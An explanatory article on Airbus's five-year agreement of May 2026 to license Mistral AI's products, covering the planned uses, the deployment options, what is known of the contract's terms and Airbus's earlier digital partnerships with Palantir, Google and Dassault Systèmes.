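# Airbus's five-year agreement to use Mistral AI technology

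## Airbus, Mistral AI and the announcement of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 Airbus, the European aerospace company, announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models. Airbus will use Mistral's technology in its commercial aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses under a five-year contract, as Berthelot and Mackenzie reported in *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing* (2026). In its press release, Airbus (2026) named four areas of possible work, from writing technical documents to running models on board aircraft and spacecraft. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's head of digital technology, spoke in the release of "trusted and responsible AI in aerospace". Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technology officer, promised faster innovation and a contribution to flight safety.

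The agreement was announced on the day of Mistral's first conference, the AI Now Summit, at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. Mistral's ticket page, *AI Now Summit*, advertised a day of talks and workshops with more than 1,400 "AI leaders". Mistral presented itself there as a supplier to heavy industry, and Airbus was one of several large companies it featured, along with the carmaker BMW and the French electricity company EDF. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) covered the event under a headline that called concrete contracts "sparse". That caution is fair, because nearly all the material from that day came from two companies with something to sell, and it described intentions more than finished work.

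### Airbus and its paperwork

*Pioneering sustainable aerospace for a safe and united world* (Airbus, 2023) lists commercial aircraft, helicopters, military transports, satellites and launchers among the company's products. In its results for 2025, Airbus (2026) reported revenue of €73.4 billion and 165,294 employees. Commercial aircraft brought in €52.6 billion, Defence and Space €13.4 billion and Helicopters €9.0 billion. These figures add up to slightly more than the total because the divisions also sell to one another. Airbus delivered 392 helicopters and 793 commercial aircraft that year, including 607 single-aisle jets from the A320 family. At the end of the year it had orders for another 8,754 commercial aircraft, about eleven years of deliveries at the 2025 rate.

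A large part of that work is producing documents. Guillaume Faury, Airbus's chief executive, explained why on 22 June 2026 in a public discussion with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, transcribed as *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026). To develop an aircraft and bring it into service, Airbus has to turn design and production data into an enormous quantity of documents, including production documents for the factory, maintenance manuals for the airlines, and evidence for the aviation authority's certification, its formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. Faury said that although the process is much the same from one aircraft to the next, Airbus has to "reinvent everything each time" because the underlying data differ. People make mistakes along the way, and each mistake sets off another round of checking and correction.

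Airbus also faces the difficulty of connecting designs and production tools from several decades ago to software that changes every few months. It still builds descendants of the A320, which first flew in February 1987. Faury said that Airbus began to digitise its processes, products and production systems about ten years ago. He also limited what he wants from AI, saying that experts will still validate the documents and Airbus will still test that what is in them works.

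### Mistral and its industrial offer

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in February 2023, according to *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023), published by École Polytechnique, where Mensch and Lample studied. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the company had 15 people when it began working with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, and about 1,000 by the time of the summit. It sells mainly to companies and governments. Later in 2026, Mistral said in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it reached 20 countries and more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus.

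Unlike most of its American competitors, Mistral lets customers run its models themselves. In *Airbus and Mistral AI*, Mensch described the product as a "portable" platform whose models, connections to customer data and employee screens can all sit on the customer's own infrastructure. The models take in text, plans, machine logs and bills of materials (lists of a product's parts), and they return text or actions. Mistral also sends its own engineers to work full-time beside the customer's specialists because, Mensch said, Mistral's people are "not experts in aerospace at all" but know what AI software can and cannot do.

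At the summit Mistral launched a package called Mistral for Industrial Engineering. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes it as combining physics models, engineering expertise and robotics while leaving customers in control of their data and production systems. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Mensch justified the package by saying that AI already automates office work and software engineering well but that other kinds of engineers are "underserved". A programmer's AI assistant can test its code within minutes, while an engineer who changes the shape of a wing may wait hours or weeks for a simulation to finish.

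Mistral used an acquisition to build the physics side. Days before the summit, Mistral (2026) announced an agreement to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian company that specialises in physics AI, meaning models trained on simulation or measurement data to predict physical quantities such as stress or airflow. More than 30 Emmi researchers and engineers joined Mistral, according to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*. The same article named Airbus as a launch customer for the simulation tools. It left open whether Mistral's product would replace the large AI programmes that such customers already run or operate alongside them as a pilot.

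### The four areas of work

Airbus called its four areas "potential" ones and added that some of the work had already begun, without specifying which.

- Industrial operations: Airbus wants to simplify complex workflows, above all by automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters.
- Engineering and design: AI-driven simulation should shorten design cycles, for example by improving the shape of a part, and AI tools should help engineers during development, testing and certification.
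- Next-generation products: the two companies will explore models that run on board aircraft and spacecraft, for instance to recognise objects automatically and so give crews a better picture of their surroundings.
- Defence: Mistral's models should support military needs such as the investigation of cyberattacks and the writing of software, on highly secure computers under the customer's control.

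Some of these uses are much closer to daily use than others. Mensch said that operational tasks can bring gains within one or two quarters, whereas design takes longer because the customer has to change its way of working. He counted on-board use among the more innovative topics. Dubois reported in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* that Pooja Narayan, who leads what Airbus calls its AI fast track, singled out maintenance documents and in-flight assistance for pilots when she spoke to Aviation Week.

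Defence does not quite belong in the same list. A coding assistant does much the same job on a military programme as on a civil one, but the two differ in where the software runs, who can see the data and who could switch it off. The same questions arise in civil work whenever Airbus handles a design it wants to keep secret.

### How the models work and where they run

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and often images, that produces text, code or instructions for other software. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that govern this calculation. During training, the developer's software adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the training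 text well. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions.

This procedure does not guarantee that the output is true. If an Airbus writer wants a maintenance instruction that includes the tightening torque for a particular bolt, a model relying only on its training may well produce a plausible but wrong number. The usual remedy is to have other software first find the relevant engineering record and add it to the model's input, which is why Mensch stressed connecting the models to Airbus's data. The model then drafts the document, and a specialist checks it.

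Physics AI works differently, although Mistral sells both in one package. Mistral (2026) says a physics model takes the geometry of an object and the conditions around it, and predicts a whole physical field, such as the pressure across a wing, in seconds. The company says it is "not an LLM [large language model] trained on simulation data". Engineers call such a fast approximation of a slow simulation a surrogate model.

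The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. With a closed model, the customer sends each request to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Mistral's current example of an open-weight model is Mistral Large 4, whose weights it released in October 2026. The model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory, so running the model takes substantial hardware.

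Open weights also differ from open source. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the material for any purpose, but Franzen reported before the release that Mistral planned a custom licence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral pitched the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Airbus is a good example of such a business. A copy of the weights on its own computers would keep working if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew the service, though Airbus's right to keep using the copy would depend on the licence. In its May announcement, Airbus did not name any model but said it would buy licences for Mistral's full range of products, which is much more than a set of downloadable weights.

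On-premises deployment means running a model on computers the customer controls, so that its data need not leave its own network. When a programmer uses the coding assistant for defence work, the request and the confidential source code it refers to go to a server inside the secure network, and the suggested code comes back the same way. Mistral doesn't need to see the request or the code. But the customer has to buy and maintain the hardware and install each new version of the model itself. That is a lot of work for tasks like routine email, so Airbus divides its use of AI. In a June 2026 account of its digital strategy, Airbus (2026) assigned self-hosted Mistral models to sensitive material, such as defence work and critical intellectual property, and kept its partnership with Google for "everyday AI".

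Some work is too sensitive for an ordinary cloud service but does not need its own machine room. It can run on a trusted cloud, which is rented computing that meets set security and legal conditions, including protection from foreign legal demands. This protection matters because a government may be able to order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data, even data it stores in another country. In July 2026 Airbus chose Scaleway, a cloud provider in the French iliad group, after a competitive tender. Scaleway (2026) listed European jurisdiction and protection against non-European laws among the criteria.

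Jestin told reporters that Airbus had assessed more than 150 technical and legal requirements, according to Marchandon and Lo Nostro in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*. One was protection against a "kill switch", which would let someone outside Airbus cut off the service. Airbus plans to move around 70 critical applications to Scaleway by the end of 2028. Mistral's models already run on Scaleway, and Jestin expected this to speed up Airbus's use of them.

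Edge AI runs furthest from the data centre, on the aircraft, helicopter or spacecraft itself. A landing aircraft cannot wait for an answer over a radio link that may be slow or fail. In an Airbus research project called the Vision Landing Application, software analyses pictures from on-board cameras to identify the features of the runway. This is meant to give the aircraft an additional, independent source of position, so that it can land automatically at airports without advanced ground equipment.

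Airbus (2026) described this project as still in the research phase and "far from commercial certification". Computing capacity and electrical power on board are strictly limited, and to get a function certified, engineers must master the hardware's behaviour and be able to see every line of code. A trillion-parameter language model therefore cannot be used for this job. Airbus traced the project to its own work since 2018 and did not mention Mistral, so the example illustrates the kind of function the partners want to explore but is not evidence of what Mistral can do in a cockpit.

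Behind most of these choices stands digital sovereignty, the ability to keep using and controlling one's data and software whatever a foreign supplier or government decides. Hajdari, in *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France's Mistral to bring AI* (2026), set the deal against growing unease in Europe about dependence on American AI providers and the reach of American law over data on American-owned infrastructure. Airbus breaks sovereignty down into four aims:

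- to keep operating without outside interruption;
- to protect data from the laws of other countries;
- to have predictable costs and avoid dependence on a single vendor;
- to help develop critical technology in Europe.

Mistral has four of its own, which concern control over data, models, computing capacity and finished systems. The lists overlap, but Airbus's is wider because it covers money and industrial policy as well as technical control. Airbus puts sovereignty first only for military applications and critical intellectual property. Elsewhere, it weighs sovereignty against having the best technology, wherever that comes from.

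The deal fits awkwardly with Airbus's aim on costs, which is to make spending predictable through long contracts while avoiding being locked in to a vendor. Five years with one AI supplier helps make spending predictable but could easily leave Airbus locked in, even though Mistral is European.

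## What is known of the contract's terms

Neither company has published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from two sentences of the May press release, in which Airbus listed what it would get. Mistral has added little. Its customer page, *Mistral helps Airbus advance trusted AI from design to flight* (2026), names the businesses involved and mentions on-premises deployment but gives no contract terms. Journalists reported the contract's length first, and Faury later stated it. Even the firmest of these statements is a company's summary of the contract, and the contract's definitions could change what that summary means in practice.

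### Licences, and where the models may run

The clearest commitment is that Airbus "will acquire licences for the full Mistral AI product suite". On the day of the announcement, Mistral expanded that suite with its industrial engineering package and a new version of Vibe, an agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision). According to Mistral, Vibe can catch up on an employee's inbox and calendar, research a question, draft a document, or take a programming job from the first request to the finished change. Licensing the full suite should mean Airbus doesn't have to negotiate again each time a team wants to try another product, which is useful when it doesn't yet know which uses will work.

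Anyone can download the weights of Mistral's open models, so much of the licences' value probably lies in the connections to company data, the employee interfaces, the agents, and any models Mistral keeps closed. Some of the suite may be of little use to Airbus, because Vibe overlaps with the Google tools it still relies on for everyday office work. Airbus has not said whether "full" means the range Mistral sold in May 2026 or whatever it sells during the contract. The second reading is more plausible, because Mistral released Large 4 only five months after the announcement, and a licence limited to the May range would soon have been out of date.

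Under the terms that Airbus published, it can run the models on its own computers, on a trusted cloud such as Scaleway's, or elsewhere, "wherever it makes sense for Airbus and its customers". The mention of customers suggests that the contract gives Airbus some right to pass the software on to them, which an ordinary business software licence often forbids. For example, an airline might be able to use its own servers to run an Airbus tool that answers mechanics' questions from the maintenance manual, though the airline might still need its own licence.

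The business news site Quartz reported the same term differently, saying the licences let Airbus deploy models on-premises, in trusted clouds, "or on board aircraft and spacecraft". Airbus listed on-board use separately, among things the two companies would explore. "Wherever it makes sense" may well be broad enough to include an aircraft, but flying with the software requires certification, which a licence from Mistral does not provide. Quartz's version therefore makes on-board use sound closer than it is.

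### Researchers, the roadmap and custom work

Airbus says the partnership "guarantees" access to Mistral's leading researchers, a stronger verb than it uses for the other terms. A business customer normally deals with a support desk or with engineers sent by the supplier, who may not decide how the supplier trains its next model. If a model kept misreading a certain type of wiring diagram, Airbus's specialists could take the problem to people able to change the training instead of building a workaround and waiting. Mistral's other large customers will also want its researchers' time, so the value of this access depends on details that Airbus hasn't given, such as the number of days per year or how quickly a researcher must respond.

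Airbus also gets influence over the product roadmap, Mistral's plan of what to build and in what order. The word in the release is "influence", while Hajdari, writing for Euronews, and Quartz both called it "a degree of influence". The two reports may not be independent, since Quartz cited Euronews elsewhere in its article. But the weaker phrase is probably more accurate in practice, because Airbus did not claim a vote or a veto and other large customers want things from the same roadmap.

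Mistral is working with ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, on high-performance parts and surrogate models, and with BMW on crash simulation. ASML is also a major investor, having put €1.3 billion into Mistral in 2025, as Berthelot and Mackenzie reported. All three manufacturers would benefit from better physics models, so Airbus may not have to push hard for them. Its influence will matter more for needs the others don't share, such as evidence for aircraft certification.

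The last term in the release, bespoke development, is worded more loosely than the others. Airbus wrote that access and influence would enable "the development of bespoke solutions for complex aerospace challenges". This describes an expected benefit of the other terms and does not commit Mistral to deliver any particular tool. In July, Marchandon and Lo Nostro gave custom work much more prominence, describing the May agreement as a partnership to "co-develop customised AI tools for aerospace and defence".

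Mensch's account of Mistral's method supports the July description. In *Airbus and Mistral AI*, he explained that Mistral's engineers choose topics together with Airbus and then work with its specialists over several quarters. The work ranges from building ordinary software around an existing model to training new models that can handle a customer's plans or the physics of its products. Mensch said these physics models are relatively small and that Mistral generally has to train them with the customer, because training requires the customer's historical data. Bespoke development therefore affects Airbus's intellectual property more than any other term does.

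### Five years, and four businesses

The public statements differ on how long the deal lasts and which parts of Airbus it covers.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Businesses or fields named | Duration given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Mistral AI, customer page | Commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence, space | None |
| 28 May | Airbus, press release | The same four | None |
| 28 May | Mistral, summit post | The same four | None, but "the next decade of innovation" |
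| 28 May | Berthelot and Mackenzie | Commercial aircraft, helicopters, space | Five years |
| Late May | Quartz | Aerospace uses, including sensitive defence work | Five years |
| 22 June | Faury, in *Airbus and Mistral AI* | Civil and military products | Five years |
| 16 July | Marchandon and Lo Nostro | Aerospace and defence | None |

Berthelot and Mackenzie did not say who gave them the five-year figure, although Mensch spoke to Bloomberg's television channel that day. Better evidence came from Airbus itself on 22 June, when Faury told the Paris Air Forum, an event organised by the newspaper La Tribune, that the company had decided on five years, which he said was not far short of an eternity in AI. The English transcript seems to be a machine translation, since it spells Jestin's name "Gestin" and switches to French partway through, so Faury's exact words are uncertain. But the five-year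 figure is unlikely to be a translation error, and it matches what Bloomberg had reported in May. The contract's length is about as well established as any of its terms except the licences.

The contract's dates are less clear, but the five-year term will end in May 2031 if it began when Airbus announced the deal. Neither company has said whether Airbus can leave early or extend the agreement. The term is longer than Mistral had existed in May 2026, when the company was a little over three years old.

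Faury said the agreement was for five years because Airbus was placing its trust in Mistral's team, not just in one or two projects. He expected some of the chosen projects to fail. This sounds like a framework agreement, in which the two sides settle the general conditions once and add individual jobs later. Neither company has used that term, but it would fit the release, in which the licences are definite and the areas of work are only "potential".

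There is little doubt that the deal covers defence, although Bloomberg's report omits the word. Bloomberg probably just shortened the name of Airbus's Defence and Space division, which handles both its military and space work. Mistral's customer page, dated six days before the announcement, already includes defence. In July, Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported that Airbus planned to use Mistral's technology for military applications and certified aviation systems.

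It is less clear what the deal commits anyone to do within those four businesses. Airbus did not specify which work had begun, so the list in its release does not prove that it has ordered, say, an object-recognition system for a helicopter. The list is also incomplete. At the Paris Air Forum, the moderator read out examples that seem to have come from Jestin. They included help for helicopter pilots, help with communication between pilots and the control tower, more automated factories, and predictive maintenance, which uses a machine's data to forecast when it will need repair. Airbus's release mentioned none of these specifically, though the help for pilots matches what Narayan told Dubois in June.

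By November, Airbus was extending the cooperation to cybersecurity, according to *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026), an article in the French news outlet La Lettre. The outlet tagged the article with the name of Stormshield, a cybersecurity company in the Airbus group. Airbus had already listed the investigation of cyberattacks among its defence uses in May, so the extension may concern security products that the group sells to others. This could have required a new contract, or it could be a new use of the existing licences if they cover Airbus's subsidiaries. The companies have also not said whether they do.

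### Small teams and a joint plan

Airbus and Mistral had already worked together before the May agreement. Faury said in June that they had done so for a year or perhaps slightly more, and later in the same conversation he said "a year or two". Airbus therefore had some experience of Mistral's people and models before it signed. The companies now have a joint work plan. Faury said Mistral was putting a lot of people and money into it, while Airbus was supplying people with set objectives. Mistral may be bearing some of the cost as an investment in a prestigious customer, but the translation of Faury's remarks is too loose to establish whether it is spending its own money.

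The transcript also describes the teams, which Airbus reportedly calls "pizza teams", a software industry term for a group small enough to share a couple of pizzas. Each has nine members: three experts from Mistral, three from Airbus, and three from the business concerned. The three from Airbus are presumably digital staff, since the transcript lists them separately from the business experts.

It is unclear who gave this description. The transcript places it at the end of an answer by Mensch, and the website's summary attributes it to him. But the speaker says Jestin had told them about the teams and mentions her concrete examples, and the moderator's next words are a list of examples. The transcription software may therefore have missed a change of speaker from Mensch to the moderator. Either way, the numbers come from Jestin at second hand.

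In drafting maintenance instructions, for example, the business experts would know which mistakes matter to a mechanic, Airbus's digital staff would know where the engineering records are and who may see them, and Mistral's engineers would know what the model can't do reliably. Mensch said Mistral's engineers regularly write additional software to get past such limits.

Small teams also limit how much the partners can attempt at once. Ten teams would need 60 people from Airbus, which had 168,754 employees at the end of June 2026. They would also need 30 from Mistral, about 3% of its staff, working full-time for one customer. Airbus has not said how many teams there are. If it wants many more than ten, Mistral will run short of suitable people long before Airbus does.

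### What the companies have kept private

Berthelot and Mackenzie reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms, as did Quartz. Airbus (2026) did not mention Mistral or the contract in the half-year results it later released, on 29 July. The omission is weak evidence about the contract's size, because Airbus is so much larger than Mistral. Airbus's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was €50.6 billion, according to ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026), while Mistral's target for the whole year was €1 billion or more. A hypothetical price of €100 million a year would be a tenth of Mistral's minimum target but only about 0.14% of Airbus's 2025 revenue, too little to require a mention in a results release.

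The pricing method matters as much as the amount. Mistral could charge by the number of employees, by the amount of text the models process, or at a flat rate. Charging by the amount of text would be awkward for document work, because a successful tool would process far more text and cost more every month. If the contract set a minimum purchase, Airbus would have to keep paying even if several projects failed, and its managers might feel pressure to use Mistral's models for jobs that another supplier's did better.

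Airbus seems free to use other suppliers, because Faury said that it has other AI partners and Google remains one of them. It is less clear whether Mistral can sell to other aircraft manufacturers. Airbus's experts will spend years showing Mistral's engineers how to turn design data into manuals and certification evidence. Without some restriction, a competitor could later buy a product improved by those lessons. But Mistral needs to grow quickly, so it has good reason to resist a restriction, or at least to charge for it.

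It is also unclear who would own a model that Mistral trained on Airbus's data. Mistral promised that the partnership would "maintain full control of critical data", but control of the data does not settle ownership of the trained weights. If Mistral further trained one of its general physics models on thousands of Airbus wing simulations, the resulting weights would draw on both Mistral's model and simulations that Airbus paid for. The contract might give the weights to Airbus, or let Mistral own them while only Airbus may use them. It would also have to specify whether Mistral can use the training methods elsewhere. Airbus has not said what data it will contribute, whereas BMW has identified the data for its own project, an archive of crash simulations larger than a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

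If a model writes the wrong tightening torque into a maintenance instruction, the checks miss it, and an airline has to inspect fifty aircraft, the airline will seek compensation from Airbus, whose name is on the manual. The liability terms in the Mistral contract determine only whether Airbus can recover any of that cost. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to an amount based on what the customer has paid. Mistral could also argue that an Airbus expert had approved the text. Airbus's insistence on human validation is sensible engineering, but it probably also leaves the company with most of the legal risk.

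When the contract ends, Airbus might lose the right to use the models on its own computers, along with updates and support. For a drafting tool, that would mean an expensive change of supplier. It would be a bigger problem for software inside an aircraft, because airlines keep aircraft for decades. Any Mistral technology in a certified product would need support for much longer than five years, under this contract or a separate one.

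A sale of Mistral could bring the same problem sooner. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in 2025, and Mensch expected it to spend about €10 billion over the next few years, mainly on data centres. With revenue of around €1 billion, Mistral will almost certainly need more outside money, some of which may be debt, though new shareholders are also likely. A change-of-control clause would let a customer renegotiate or leave if another company took over Mistral. Airbus has an obvious reason to ask for one, because it wants European partners to handle its intellectual property and sensitive data in military and certified systems. If a non-European company bought Mistral, the copies on Airbus's machines would run as before, but the new owner would employ the researchers and control the roadmap.

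## Airbus's digital strategy before the agreement

Mistral is the latest of several software companies that Airbus depends on. In *Airbus and Mistral AI*, Faury said Airbus began digitising about ten years ago. Its relationship with Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses large datasets, began around the same time, in 2015 according to Palantir.

### Skywise and Palantir

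Airbus first used Palantir's software in its own manufacturing, engineering and services. In June 2017 the two companies extended this work to airlines through Skywise, a shared data platform. According to Airbus (2017), airlines can put their work orders, flight schedules, spare-parts records and sensor readings on the platform. Airbus also planned to add records that airlines had long shared with it but were kept on isolated servers, such as pilot reports and the history of replaced parts. Skywise runs on Foundry, Palantir's general data software (Airbus, 2019).

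One of the main uses is predictive maintenance. Suppose an airline with thirty aircraft sees a certain valve fail twice a year, too rarely to reveal a reliable pattern. If a hundred airlines share their records, software can compare sensor readings from the days before several hundred failures with readings from healthy valves. It can warn an airline when a valve starts to behave like those that failed, so mechanics can replace it overnight instead of after a cancelled flight. Airbus encouraged airlines to share data by saying that predictions become more accurate as they contribute more. It aggregates and anonymises the data, which matters because the airlines compete with one another.

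Airbus also had to collect more data in the air. An A320 could previously record only about 400 parameters, such as a temperature or a valve position. A new on-board module raised that to roughly 24,000, according to an Airbus press release in Runway Girl Network's *Airbus data platform Skywise gains market traction*. AirAsia, Asiana Airlines and Etihad Airways were the first to subscribe. easyJet had already used Skywise in trials to remove parts before they failed and planned to have the module installed across its A320 fleet by summer 2019, according to 50SkyShades' *Airbus Skywise data platform gains momentum*.

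The best-documented result is that people use the platform. Palantir counts more than 50,000 users, and Airbus gives more than 48,000 on its product page. The financial benefit is less certain. Flaig reports in *AI won’t take your job but someone who knows AI will* that Jestin told the Paris Air Show in June 2025 that Skywise saves its customers a total of $200 million a year. Airbus sells the platform, and the figure came without a breakdown of how much was saved by preventing failures and how much by, say, quicker reporting.

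### Google for the office, Dassault Systèmes for design

In March 2018 Airbus told its staff that it would replace Microsoft Office with G Suite, Google's email, document and collaboration software, now called Workspace. Reuters saw the memo, and its report in The Express Tribune (2018) described a plan to move all 130,000 employees to it within 18 months. Luc Hennekens, then Airbus's chief information officer, said the company needed tools for "rapid innovation, speed and agility in execution", according to iTnews' *Airbus ditches Microsoft Office for Google*.

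The clearest known benefit of Google's tools came during the pandemic. Airbus had kept its documents and email on its own premises, so people at home had to connect to the company network to reach them. Rhys Phillips, who led the effort to get staff using the new software, said in Vocal Video's *Rhys Phillips Airbus V2* (2021) that the tools were instrumental when employees had to work from home. Phillips had an interest in the project looking successful, but the claim is plausible. Airbus has since changed direction for sensitive work. In 2018 it was moving files off its own computers, but in 2026 it bought licences to run AI models on them.

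Airbus made a deeper change in February 2019, when it signed a five-year memorandum of agreement with Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of engineering software. Airbus (2019) said it would use the company's 3DEXPERIENCE platform to hold information from design to operations in a single data model. Airbus's Digital Design, Manufacturing & Services (DDMS) programme depends on this platform. The two companies had worked together before. Dassault Systèmes says Airbus sites used to keep separate digital mock-ups (3D computer models of an aircraft), which caused duplicated work and errors until Airbus brought its teams into one application for the A350.

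With DDMS, Airbus wants designers and production planners to work in parallel. Suppose a designer places a bracket where a fitter's tool can't reach it. If the planners see the design only when it is finished, correcting it may require new drawings and parts and cause a delay. If everyone works in the same model from the start, the designer can move the bracket that afternoon. Software can also use the shared model to trace which factory instructions and manual pages depend on the bracket and mark them for revision.

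Airbus has said more about its ambitions for DDMS than about its results. Airbus's *Preparing the next generation of aircraft* lists shorter development times and lower costs among the aims, and names two projects, the A321XLR (a long-range version of the A320 family) and the Future Combat Air System (a European military programme). Airbus credits the A321XLR with 30% lower fuel burn per seat than older competing aircraft, but this figure doesn't show how much time or money the digital tools saved.

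The partners extended their agreement in the last quarter of 2024 and announced it the following April. Dassault Systèmes (2025) said that more than 20,000 people, some of them at Airbus's suppliers, would use the platform for all new civil and military aircraft and helicopters. It can run on-premises or on a sovereign cloud. In 2019 Airbus had promised to make DDMS "a company-wide reality" for every division and product line, so the change has probably taken longer than it first hoped. The extended agreement emphasises new programmes, but most of the airliners Airbus delivers belong to the A320 family, whose original design is some forty years old, and many of their records are probably in older systems.

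### Generative AI, from 600 ideas to about 20 projects

Airbus put Jestin in charge of much of this work in July 2021, when she joined the executive committee, reporting directly to Faury, according to Airbus (2021). Her remit includes data analytics, AI, digital security and the continued introduction of DDMS. Fabrice Valentin, the head of advanced analytics and AI, is responsible for the company's global AI strategy, according to Airbus. Jestin said in June 2025 that Airbus was investing $50 million a year in AI and had 250 experts who could identify and develop uses for it. That investment was less than 0.1% of the company's annual revenue.

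In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, Airbus set up a company-wide working group on generative AI. Airbus (2024) reported that the group identified 600 possible uses in less than a year, including engineering assistants, contract analysis, recruitment, purchasing and the study of cyber threats. CIMdata (2025) published slides from a 2025 conference, marked as Airbus's, that cover a similarly wide range of uses, from business intelligence to visual inspection in the factory and flight software engineering. The slides include older kinds of AI as well as generative AI.

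One full-scale trial gave factory workers a chatbot for the standard instructions they follow when building an aircraft. Valentin gave the example of a worker who needs to know which torque spanner to use for an operation and can ask in ordinary language instead of going through many pages on a tablet. Another trial tested whether generative AI could help after-sales staff answer questions faster. Valentin thought the technology was unlikely to design future aircraft from scratch, but found it promising for handling complex technical documents. Jestin cautioned that large-scale use would take time in some areas because of aviation rules.

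Jestin's own department had a more complete success with its 40 old mainframe applications. They required Cobol, and she told Flaig that nobody else there could program in it. The department used AI to rebuild the documentation of what the applications did and how, which helped it move to the next generation of systems. But software is an easier case, because the code determines what a program does and engineers can compare the old and new versions by running them side by side. A factory instruction also has to match a physical aircraft and the tools on the shop floor.

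It is hard to tell which models Airbus used in most of these trials. The company did not name the model or supplier for the factory chatbot or the after-sales experiment. Jestin did name Google's Gemini, which she said half the workforce, or nearly 80,000 people, was using by June 2025. Palantir says it offers "multiple LLMs" in its work for Airbus but does not name them. Mistral may have supplied models for some of the later trials, since Faury said in June 2026 that the two companies had been working together for at least a year. The disappointing results therefore do not show that American models failed or that Mistral's will do better.

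At a conference in December 2025, Faury said that Airbus had launched "something like 600 projects", most of them small, and had concluded that they "were not very efficient" (*Guillaume Faury CEO Airbus at Adopt AI*, 2025). It had cut them to roughly 20 that could make a significant difference. He called the experience "probably a necessary pain", because it helped staff to understand AI and fear it less. Airbus had trained between 70,000 and 80,000 people by then. The 600 projects may be the same 600 ideas that Airbus counted in 2024, in which case some probably never reached a working trial.

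Six months later, in *Airbus and Mistral AI*, Faury was blunter. He said Airbus had tried many uses since ChatGPT arrived, had become "quite dispersed" and had, he thought, put in more money than it gained. It still had no productivity gains to report, he said. Promoting the new partnership gave him a reason to make Airbus's earlier efforts look disorganized, but he had already described the cut in December, well before the announcement. Neither statement came with accounts, so the size of the loss is unknown.

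Having so many projects was a problem because it left little money for each. If Airbus had divided its entire annual AI budget of $50 million equally among 600 projects, each would have received about $83,000, probably less than one experienced engineer costs per year. That might pay for a demonstration, but not for connecting a model to old engineering databases, testing its answers and training the people who use it. With 20 projects, each would have received $2.5 million. The actual amounts will have differed because the budget also covers older kinds of AI and the projects did not all run at once.

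Concentrating on 20 large projects carries its own risk, because each failure costs more than it would among 600 small ones. Jestin said that Airbus screens potential projects and ranks them by risk, and she acknowledged "big failure" among the earlier uses. Faury did not list the 20 remaining projects in his answer, so it is unclear how many became part of the work with Mistral. He also said in December that Airbus was "not yet there" with agents and was only beginning to understand how it would use them. Less than six months later, the company agreed to license a product suite that includes an agent.

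### What the Mistral agreement continues and what it changes

The new agreement depends on the older data programmes. Jestin said in 2025 that data quality was the biggest challenge in applying AI. She said that large companies' data sit in separate applications, so the first job is to gather them in one place and check them. Faury said a year later that AI obviously needs data. A better model from Mistral can't make up for engineering records that are missing or wrong.

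Suppose several airlines report that a pump is wearing out early, and Airbus wants to revise the maintenance instruction. The evidence of wear is in Skywise, which runs on Palantir's software. The pump's design record may be in Dassault Systèmes' platform or, for an older aircraft, in another system. A Mistral model could draft the revision, but only after Airbus had connected it to both systems. Airbus would also have to check its agreements with the airlines, which shared their data to improve maintenance and may not have agreed to let Airbus use it to train another company's models.

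This gives the earlier suppliers some power over how well Mistral's tools work. They could charge for the connections or promote their own AI tools, which both already offer. Palantir, for example, would probably prefer Airbus to use language models through its own software.

Airbus has also made long commitments to software suppliers before. Its 2019 agreement with Dassault Systèmes had the same five-year term as the Mistral contract, and Airbus extended it. It has used Palantir's software for more than ten years and began its move to Google's office software in 2018. These precedents suggest that the Mistral agreement could well outlast its first term if the tools become part of daily work, and that leaving would become harder each year, because replacing a platform is a large project once thousands of people and hundreds of data connections depend on it.

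Airbus was already using a French company for some of its most important engineering software, so the change is that it now has a European partner for generative AI, alongside Google. Faury said Airbus wanted to go beyond "office AI" and use the technology in its core processes, production and products, which he called "very sovereign topics". For those, he wanted a partner close to Airbus and "very European".

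The move from office work to core processes is partly a change of scale. Skywise and DDMS have dealt with maintenance, design and production from the beginning, and Airbus already used older forms of AI for quality checks and for refuelling military aircraft in flight. Among its generative AI trials, the factory chatbot and the engineering assistants also had little to do with office work. With Mistral, Airbus is putting more people and money behind such uses and getting help from the company that trains the models. The agreement therefore reorganises Airbus's generative AI work more than it breaks with the earlier digital strategy. In the Airbus announcement of May 2026, three years after the working group began, Jestin said the partners were "building the foundations" for current and future products, which suggests that she also saw the agreement as an early stage.

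### The suppliers that remain

Airbus renewed its contract with Palantir for several years in February 2026, three months before it announced the Mistral agreement. Palantir will continue to provide Skywise and says Airbus can move the platform to a sovereign cloud. This would change who controls the computers, but Airbus would still rely on an American company to maintain and update the software. The May announcement does not suggest that Mistral will replace Palantir. Mistral's models can read data and use it to draft documents, whereas Skywise combines the data from Airbus and airlines.

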